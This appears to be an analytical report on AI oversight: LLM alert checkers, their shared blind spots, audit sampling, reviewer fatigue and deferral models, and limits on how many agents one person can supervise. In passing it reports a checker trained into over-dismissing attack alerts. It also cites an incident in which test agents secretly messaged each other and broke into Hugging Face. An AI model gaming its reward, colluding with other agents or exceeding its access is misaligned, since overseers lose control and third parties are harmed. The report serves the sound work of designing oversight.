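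### Alert triage in security centres

Security centres have the longest record of automatic checking, which they call triage. Ndichu and colleagues collected results from real alerts, and some are impressive. At one organisation, a screening program built by Ban and colleagues caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. A later system from the same group halved false positives. DeepCASE, which groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge each group at once, cut analysts' workload by about 90%.

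Only 9 of the survey's 87 core studies used real operational alerts or a working deployment, and four of those nine share authors with the survey. Only one of the 87 tested its system in more than one setting, so a centre that installs one of these programs can't assume it will perform as published.

Many of the programs learn from analysts' past decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one called AACT, which imitates analysts to close harmless alerts. Ndichu and colleagues warn that software can pick up biases from the decisions of tired analysts. If analysts have been dismissing a type of alert without reading it, a program that copies them will dismiss those alerts too, and more quickly.

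Language models are a newer way to check reports. Canale tested them in a simulated company network where the detectors had found 39 of 73 attacks and raised about 33 false alarms a day. Using Gemini 4 to check the alerts cut false alarms to about three a day, but it also removed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, so only 69% of the detected attacks still had an alert.

Canale got better results, partly by limiting which alerts the model could dismiss and partly by using better detectors ahead of it. In his recommended design, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close any other alert only if it labels the alert harmless with a stated confidence of at least 90%. In three simulations, the detectors found 127 attacks, of which 102 reached the analysts whatever the model decided. The model cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and dismissed none of the other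 25 attacks, but in three new simulations it dismissed 4 out of 23.

Duplicate alerts also kept attacks from being missed. The model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the model left open. Merging related alerts before checking them would save work, but each problem would then have only one chance of reaching a person.

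The same bypass would suit the 10,000-check example. If reports above the conservative threshold skipped the checker, the supervisor would see 9.1 real problems a day instead of 8.6, along with about 13 more false alarms. The extra reports would take less than half an hour a day to review, which is a far better trade-off than lowering the detector's threshold.

Training can make a checker too quick to dismiss alerts. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, 0.5 for sending an attack for review and 0 for sending a false alarm for review. If p is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it gives an average reward of 1 − 2p and sending it for review gives 0.5p, so closing is the better choice whenever p is below 40%. In all six training runs, the share of unfamiliar kinds of attack that the model closed rose from 36% to between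 43% and 86%. Canale thinks the reward is the likely cause but could not test this directly. Where only 1.1% of reports are genuine, a similar reward would favour dismissing nearly everything.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, to five checkers built on GPT-4.1 that could search the surrounding logs. The checkers missed between 40% and 70% of the attacks. A common mistake was to treat an empty search as proof that nothing was wrong. One checker, which searched step by step, dismissed 30% of attack alerts when it found at least one record and 99% when it found none.

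Asking a model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-reviewing checker corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. A second review helped in auto mode, perhaps because the reasoning stage starts again from the original material and has no earlier argument of its own to reinterpret.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a checker in which one agent investigates each alert and commits to a verdict. A second agent, which can't read the first agent's private reasoning, challenges the verdict, and a judge either decides or orders more searches. The judge needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The checker missed 3.1% of the attacks and passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

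The test was easier than it appears from those figures. Two detection rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Nobody would have known that beforehand, and the new design did far better than the other five on the same alerts. But the researchers had also used those alerts to work out what was going wrong, and the test provides little evidence of how well the design would work when real and false reports look alike.

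### Blind spots in common

The main objection to using one language model to check the work of others is that they may all make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that the verdicts of a panel of nine models were worth about as much as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

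Choosing better or more varied models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlapped more when the models came from the same developer, but also when they were individually more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of automated judge went wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little. In the price service, if a checker shared the second agent's assumption that writing straight to the database is safe, it would dismiss a correct report about those writes.

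People and software can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%). They refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. A person who reviews commands after an automatic checker will therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than you would expect from their overall record.

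The overlap is far from total, however. Tsegai and colleagues used the same model in all five of their original checkers. The best single checker caught 60% of the attacks, while the five together caught 88%, counting every attack that at least one of them caught. Passing on every alert that any of the five wanted to pass on would also have let through 14% of the harmless ones. Changing how a model investigates can evidently change which errors it makes. A test that runs the merged code should share fewer mistakes with the detector than another reading of the same text would.

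### Auditing the discarded reports

If an automatic checker discards a genuine report, nobody learns of the problem until the damage appears, whereas a supervisor who wrongly dismisses an alert has at least seen it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes a similar point about pairs of models, which raise no flag when they agree, even if both are wrong.

The usual reply is to keep every discarded report and have a person examine a random sample. In the 10,000-check example, the checker discards about 833 reports a day, roughly one of them genuine. If a share r of the discarded reports is genuine, the number she must examine for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

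n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r), or about 3 / r when r is small

With r at about 1 in 880, n is about 2,600. At two minutes each, that is 88 hours of work, or nearly three months at an hour a day. With the accuracy assumed earlier, she would also wrongly call about 175 of the harmless reports genuine and would need to look at those again.

A short audit that finds no genuine reports provides little reassurance. If she examined 300 discarded reports and all were false, as many as 1% of all discarded reports could still be genuine. The checker would then be discarding more than eight real problems a day, nearly everything the detector had caught. Audits are better at revealing a checker that has broken down. If a change to the agents' code made the checker discard half of all genuine reports, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them after examining about 530 discarded reports, which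 would take 18 days at an hour a day.

She can find mistakes faster by sampling the reports that the checker was least sure about. If the least certain tenth contained half of the wrongly discarded reports, sampling only from that tenth would also cut the number needed to about 530. To estimate the overall miss rate, she would still have to sample the other reports and weight each group by its size. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, shows why this is needed with an example in which 2% of work items are defective. A plain sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the estimated detection rate by 50 percentage points.

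Doubtful dismissals are the wrong place to look for blind spots, because a checker with a blind spot may be wrong and confident. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *The Alignment Flywheel*, propose giving priority to the confident verdicts. Their system has an "oracle", a program that scores an agent's proposed actions for safety and states how uncertain it is. Automated testers look for dangerous actions that the oracle calls safe, and a two-part "double-filter pipeline" handles what they find:

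1. The verification filter puts the cases in order, with those where the oracle was most certain near the top, and compares each with written rules. Only confirmed violations go further.
2. The refinement filter groups the confirmed violations by type of failure and turns each group into one repair job. The repair changes the oracle and its records and leaves the agent alone.

People or programs can fill each role. The filters are meant to keep whoever verifies and repairs the automated findings from getting too many at once.

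The pipeline is a proposal, and nobody has yet measured how many real failures it would catch. In one demonstration, a simple stand-in for an oracle judged 15 fixed cases from an imaginary patient-message service. It sent nine to a person at first and none after two rounds of repairs, but the repairs targeted those same cases. Malomgré and Simoens say their demonstrations don't establish safety in real use, and that the cost of human review needs further study.

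Measuring the checker with planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for testing supervisors, takes less of the supervisor's time because it doesn't require reading harmless reports. If the checker keeps 90 of 100 genuine problems planted among the detector's reports, the true share it keeps is probably between 83% and 94%. But planted problems can only cover kinds of clash that somebody has already thought of.

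## Deciding how much to send to human reviewers

After software has ranked and checked the reports, somebody still has to decide how many cases to escalate, or pass to a human reviewer. These cases include both alerts about clashing agents and requests for approval before a single agent acts. Each one takes attention that another case might have needed more. A reviewer's capacity is the number of cases she can handle in a given period before her reviews get worse, and escalating more than that can let more problems through.

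### A reviewer who gets worse as she goes

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying to a test site. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and deliberately included many that were hard to judge. A program scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold went ahead, and the rest went to a person. Each outcome carried a penalty, and the policy with the lowest total penalty sent every action to a person.

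| Turan's label | The action goes ahead | The action goes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Letting all 125 actions go ahead would carry a penalty of 1,810 points, and sending them all to a person would carry a penalty of 73. The table assumes that the person always decides correctly, which makes the penalty for escalating everything look low.

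Turan then drops that assumption. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action (one that needs approval or should be blocked) becomes

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where l is the number of reviews so far and C is her capacity. With C at 25, she catches everything for the first 25 reviews. At 40 reviews, r is 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.7, and at 60 it is 1 − 0.02 × 35 = 0.3. From 65 onwards it stays at 0.2.

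| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything goes to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything is worse in all three cases because the reviewer wears herself out on safe actions and then approves dangerous ones.

This result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to data from real people. The labels are also one author's judgements, and no human reviewers took part. To see how much others might disagree, Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three characters in turn, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. The pragmatic character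 labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45.

The best share to escalate also depends on how many actions arrive and how many are dangerous. Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so escalating 64% is not a suitable target.

The formula suggests that the large share of dangerous actions let through is due more to the reviewer than to the scoring program's difficulty with hard cases, which Turan blames. If the program were perfect and escalated only the 83 dangerous actions, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would still approve about 37% of them, compared with 42% under the best real policy. That reviewer is also assumed to make no mistakes at the start of the day, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

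### Learning to defer

The idea of a reviewer who tires comes from research on learning to defer, in which software learns which cases to decide itself and which to leave to a person. Older systems passed on the cases where the software was least sure. Software that learns to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be right, and gives each case to whichever is more likely to be right. If the software is 70% likely to be right about a case and the person 60%, the software keeps it, even if it is one of the cases the software is least sure about.

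The basic method treats all errors as equally bad and the person as tireless and always available. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called DeCCaF, which accounts for the fact that some errors are worse than others and that people's time is limited.

Limited time changes which cases the best reviewer should get. Suppose Ana is 95% likely to be right about case 1 and 90% about case 2, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Ana has time for only one case, so Ben takes the other. Software that went through the cases in order would give Ana case 1, because she is more likely to be right than Ben, and the two would make 1.55 correct decisions on average. If she takes case 2 instead, the average is 1.8.

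DeCCaF makes this choice for a whole batch at once. One model estimates the chance that each case is fraudulent, and another estimates the chance that each analyst would judge it correctly. A solver then looks for the assignment with the highest expected number of correct decisions that keeps each analyst within their case limit. The training weights each case in proportion to the harm of getting it wrong.

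The test used simulated applications for bank accounts. Nine simulated analysts and one automatic classifier each took about a tenth of the alerts. In the main setting, missing a fraud counted as about 17.5 times as bad as rejecting an honest applicant. Per 100 alerts, errors were as bad as 4.58 missed frauds when the classifier decided everything, 4.0 when alerts were assigned at random, and 3.4 when DeCCaF assigned them. So about half of the improvement came from involving people and half from choosing their cases well.

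Across six settings, DeCCaF cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, apparently compared with an earlier deferral method. In one setting, it did no better than random assignment, and its predictions of which analysts would be right were no better than chance.

Good predictions require many past decisions with known answers. DeCCaF had about 2,900 per analyst, and about 11% of them concerned real fraud. At the liberal detector's precision of 1.1%, 2,900 alerts would include only about 32 real coordination problems, which is very few to learn a supervisor's strengths from.

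Alves and colleagues also warn that such a system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose record would then look worse than the other analysts'. They suggest giving every analyst some cases at random, which would allow a fair comparison and provide fresh training data.

### Planning around fatigue

DeCCaF treats an analyst as equally accurate all day. FALCON, the system Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), accounts for fatigue. The simulated reviewer's accuracy rises during a brief warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve to a floor. In one example session of 200 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after 10 cases, falls to 85% by the 75th and levels off near 70%. The reviewer tires only from the cases she reviews, and she recovers between sessions.

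Each review affects the ones after it, so FALCON can't treat cases separately. It learns by trial and error over whole sessions, taking into account each case and how many the reviewer has already done. The training rewards correct decisions and penalises sessions in which the reviewer's share of the work falls outside set limits. For example, limits of 55% and 65% give the reviewer about 60% of the cases. The lower limit keeps the reviewer involved even when the software could manage alone.

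Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four sets of images, averaging accuracy over every possible division of work between person and software. FALCON beat the best of the others by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points. On one set, where every method had trained on the fatigue curve used in the test, its lead was 0.8 points for a reviewer who hardly tired and 5.0 points for one whose accuracy collapsed within 80 cases.

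All the reviewers were simulated, and every case tired them equally, regardless of difficulty. The researchers also tested a fatigue curve from a study of radiologists, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms read in a row. FALCON still performed better than the alternatives when a simulated reviewer followed that curve.

The speed of the decline makes a large difference to how much a supervisor should review. Leaving aside the time it takes, one more review is worthwhile if

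p × r > s × D

where p is the chance that the case is a genuine problem, r is the reviewer's current chance of catching one, s is the accuracy she loses with each review, and D is the number of genuine problems still to reach her while she is declining. The left side is what the review can be expected to catch, and the right side is what it will make her miss later.

Suppose five genuine problems are still to come. On Turan's curve, s is 0.02, so with r at 0.8 a case is worth reviewing only if it is at least 12.5% likely to be genuine. On the radiologists' curve, s is 0.0012, and with r at 0.72 a chance of about 0.8% is enough. The liberal detector's reports are 1.1% likely to be genuine on average, so reviewing an average report would help on the radiologists' curve but do harm on Turan's. Anthropic's testers provide two rough points on a curve for reviewing one agent's commands, but nobody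 seems to have measured one for coordination alerts.

### A bar that moves with the queue

FALCON counts the cases a person has finished but not the ones that are waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make the bar for escalation depend on the queue. In their model, software produces an answer with a confidence level and then either returns the answer or sends the question to an expert. The cost of escalating includes the expert's time and the extra waiting it causes for later questions. The best rule is to escalate if

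chance that the software is right < 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of a wrong answer)

Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 points. If the queue is empty and escalating carries a penalty of 1 point, every answer that is less than 90% likely to be right goes to the expert. If the queue is long and the penalty for escalating is 4 points, only answers that are less than 60% likely to be right do.

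The software can learn how often answers at each confidence level are right only from the answers the expert reviews. If it overestimates a level's accuracy at the start, it stops escalating those answers and has no way to correct the estimate. The algorithm therefore treats its answers as less reliable than they appear until enough reviews show otherwise. A supervisor's software could go wrong in the same way if it stopped escalating a type of alert after a few false ones.

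In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made a large difference when questions piled up, but none when the expert could deal with each question before the next arrived. The rule from Saketos and colleagues accounts for the queue but assumes that the expert is always right and never tires. FALCON does model fatigue, but it leaves out the queue.

### Load limits, risk tiers and pauses

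An organisation can use simpler controls to limit reviewers' workload without modelling their fatigue. Reid and colleagues call it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more activity than people can properly review, and point out that this can last a long time before a failure reveals it. They recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk level and time period. The organisation tracks how long cases have been queued, approvals per hour, time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the agents. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. Slowing the agents turns overload into delay, which people notice sooner than careless approvals.

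Somebody also has to decide which work stops while a case waits for review. Jarmak suggests pausing the single action, the agent's whole task, the codebase or the entire team, and adds that each escalation should name the person who decides and the event that restarts the work. Agents that carry on in the meantime may build on something the reviewer then rejects, while stopping them all lets one doubtful case delay hundreds of harmless jobs. For the price service, it would be sensible to pause the bulk update and any later edit that relies on it. The reviewer also needs the power to stop agents and undo their work, because a rejection may otherwise have no effect.

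*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal framework in which an agent's mandate sets the rate at which it escalates decisions to humans. A flood of escalations would either narrow what the agent may do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the reviewers' workload, but requiring a second approver increases it, so that option helps only if someone has time to spare. People can also overload a reviewer on purpose, so a sudden flood is a reason to restrict the agents before trying to review faster.

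Risk tiers determine which cases need human review. Reid and colleagues would let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and have people review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact or directed outside the organisation, as well as those where confidence is low. Tiers that rate one action at a time work poorly for coordination problems. Both edits to the price service are small and easy to reverse, so both would skip human review. Rating the merged program would work better, because anything that can change what a customer pays belongs in a high tier.

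These controls are recommendations, but some experimental evidence supports sending people fewer, better-chosen cases. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%. The agents in that experiment were misbehaving in secret, so the gain may differ for conflicts between honest agents.

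### Testing what reviewers catch

To set a load limit, an organisation needs to know the workload at which reviews get worse. Reid and colleagues, like Mitchell and colleagues, suggest measuring this with seeded errors, which are known faults planted among the cases under review. The organisation can also have people settle real past cases with plenty of time, then see how many of the same problems reviewers catch under a normal load. If they catch 90% with plenty of time and 60% on a normal day, the workload is the likely cause of the difference.

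A seeded error must be harmless if a reviewer approves it. In its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic changed only the text of the permission prompt, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. A test for the price service could show the supervisor an invented pair of edits and discard her decision.

Spreading seeded errors through the day would also let the organisation measure the curve that Turan had to assume, but slowly. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of seeded errors in her first hour and 60% in her last. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, the organisation would need about 80 seeded errors in each of those two hours, which would take 40 working days at two an hour. Pooling several reviewers' results would be faster and would avoid singling anyone out.

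### How many agents one person can supervise

The number of agents a supervisor can handle is roughly

N = T / (a × t)

where T is the time she has for reviewing each day, a is the number of alerts per agent per day, and t is the time per alert. In the 10,000-check example, a team of 100 agents and a threshold of 2 produce about 236 alerts a day, or 2.36 per agent. At two minutes an alert, each agent takes up 4.7 minutes of her day, and eight hours are enough for 101 agents.

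The formula treats *a* as fixed, which suits requests for approval. But when a detector compares every pair of agents, alerts per agent rise with team size. The table shows both cases for the same detector.

| Review time a day | Agents, if alerts per agent stay constant | Agents, if the detector compares every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50 | 71 |
| 8 hours | 101 | 101 |
| 16 hours (two supervisors) | 203 | 143 |

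With pairwise comparison, a second supervisor allows only about 40% more agents.

These supervisors have no slack, and that causes long delays. If alerts arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait in the standard model of a simple queue is

wait = t × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of her time that alerts take up. With reviews of two minutes on average, an alert waits 2 minutes if she is busy half the time, 18 minutes if she is busy 90% of the time, and more than an hour and a half at 98%, which is the load from 100 agents in an eight-hour day. Related alerts arrive in bursts and make the waits longer still. Planning to fill 80% of her time would cut the average wait to 8 minutes and lower the limit from 101 agents to about 90.

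Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, thinks a person can keep track of far fewer agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". He offers no calculation, but by the formula, a limit of ten means each agent takes 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. That limit is plausible for someone who follows everything the agents do, but much too strict for someone who responds only to alerts.

### More reviewers, fewer agents or fewer escalations

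Davenport would outlaw large groups of agents. Among other incidents, he cites one in which 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to message one another, and 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The incident is a good reason to worry about large groups, but it doesn't show that the limit should be ten. Shrinking a team cuts pairwise alerts quickly, since half as many agents make about a quarter as many pairs, but it also loses work that the agents would have done properly. Pausing some agents only while the review queue is long loses less of that work.

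Hiring more reviewers reduces fatigue. If two of Turan's reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, split the 125 actions and the dangerous ones were evenly spread, they would miss about 23% of the dangerous actions. One reviewer who took all 125 would miss just over half. It is better for the two to divide the alerts than the agents, because if each supervised 50 of 100 agents, about half of all possible pairs of agents would be split between them, and neither supervisor would know both agents' work.

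Escalating fewer cases takes the fewest resources, but it works only if the software can identify the cases that matter. If its scores are uninformative, it is as likely to drop a real problem as a false alarm. However, people who get too many requests may turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have either done that or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. Without selective escalation, people may therefore review nothing rather than review everything carefully.

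In Claude Code, auto mode has already replaced most routine approval of single actions. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with paid testers, because flagged sessions are not a random sample and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

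This approach still includes some human review. Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and engineers at Adobe and Nuro, which both use auto mode, review the finished code changes. Coordination problems are easier to find in finished changes than in single commands. The clash in the price service, for example, doesn't exist until both edits have been made, and a reviewer has to see them together to catch it.

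To keep reviewers in practice, Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people even where software could take over.

A supervisor of a team of coding agents probably uses her time best by reviewing likely clashes between agents and irreversible changes, while automatic checks handle reversible actions by single agents. The organisation can then add agents until she starts to miss errors planted to test her. After that, a second reviewer is worth paying for if the extra agents' work is worth more than that reviewer's time. If reviewers compare agents' work in pairs, each new reviewer allows for fewer extra agents than the one before.
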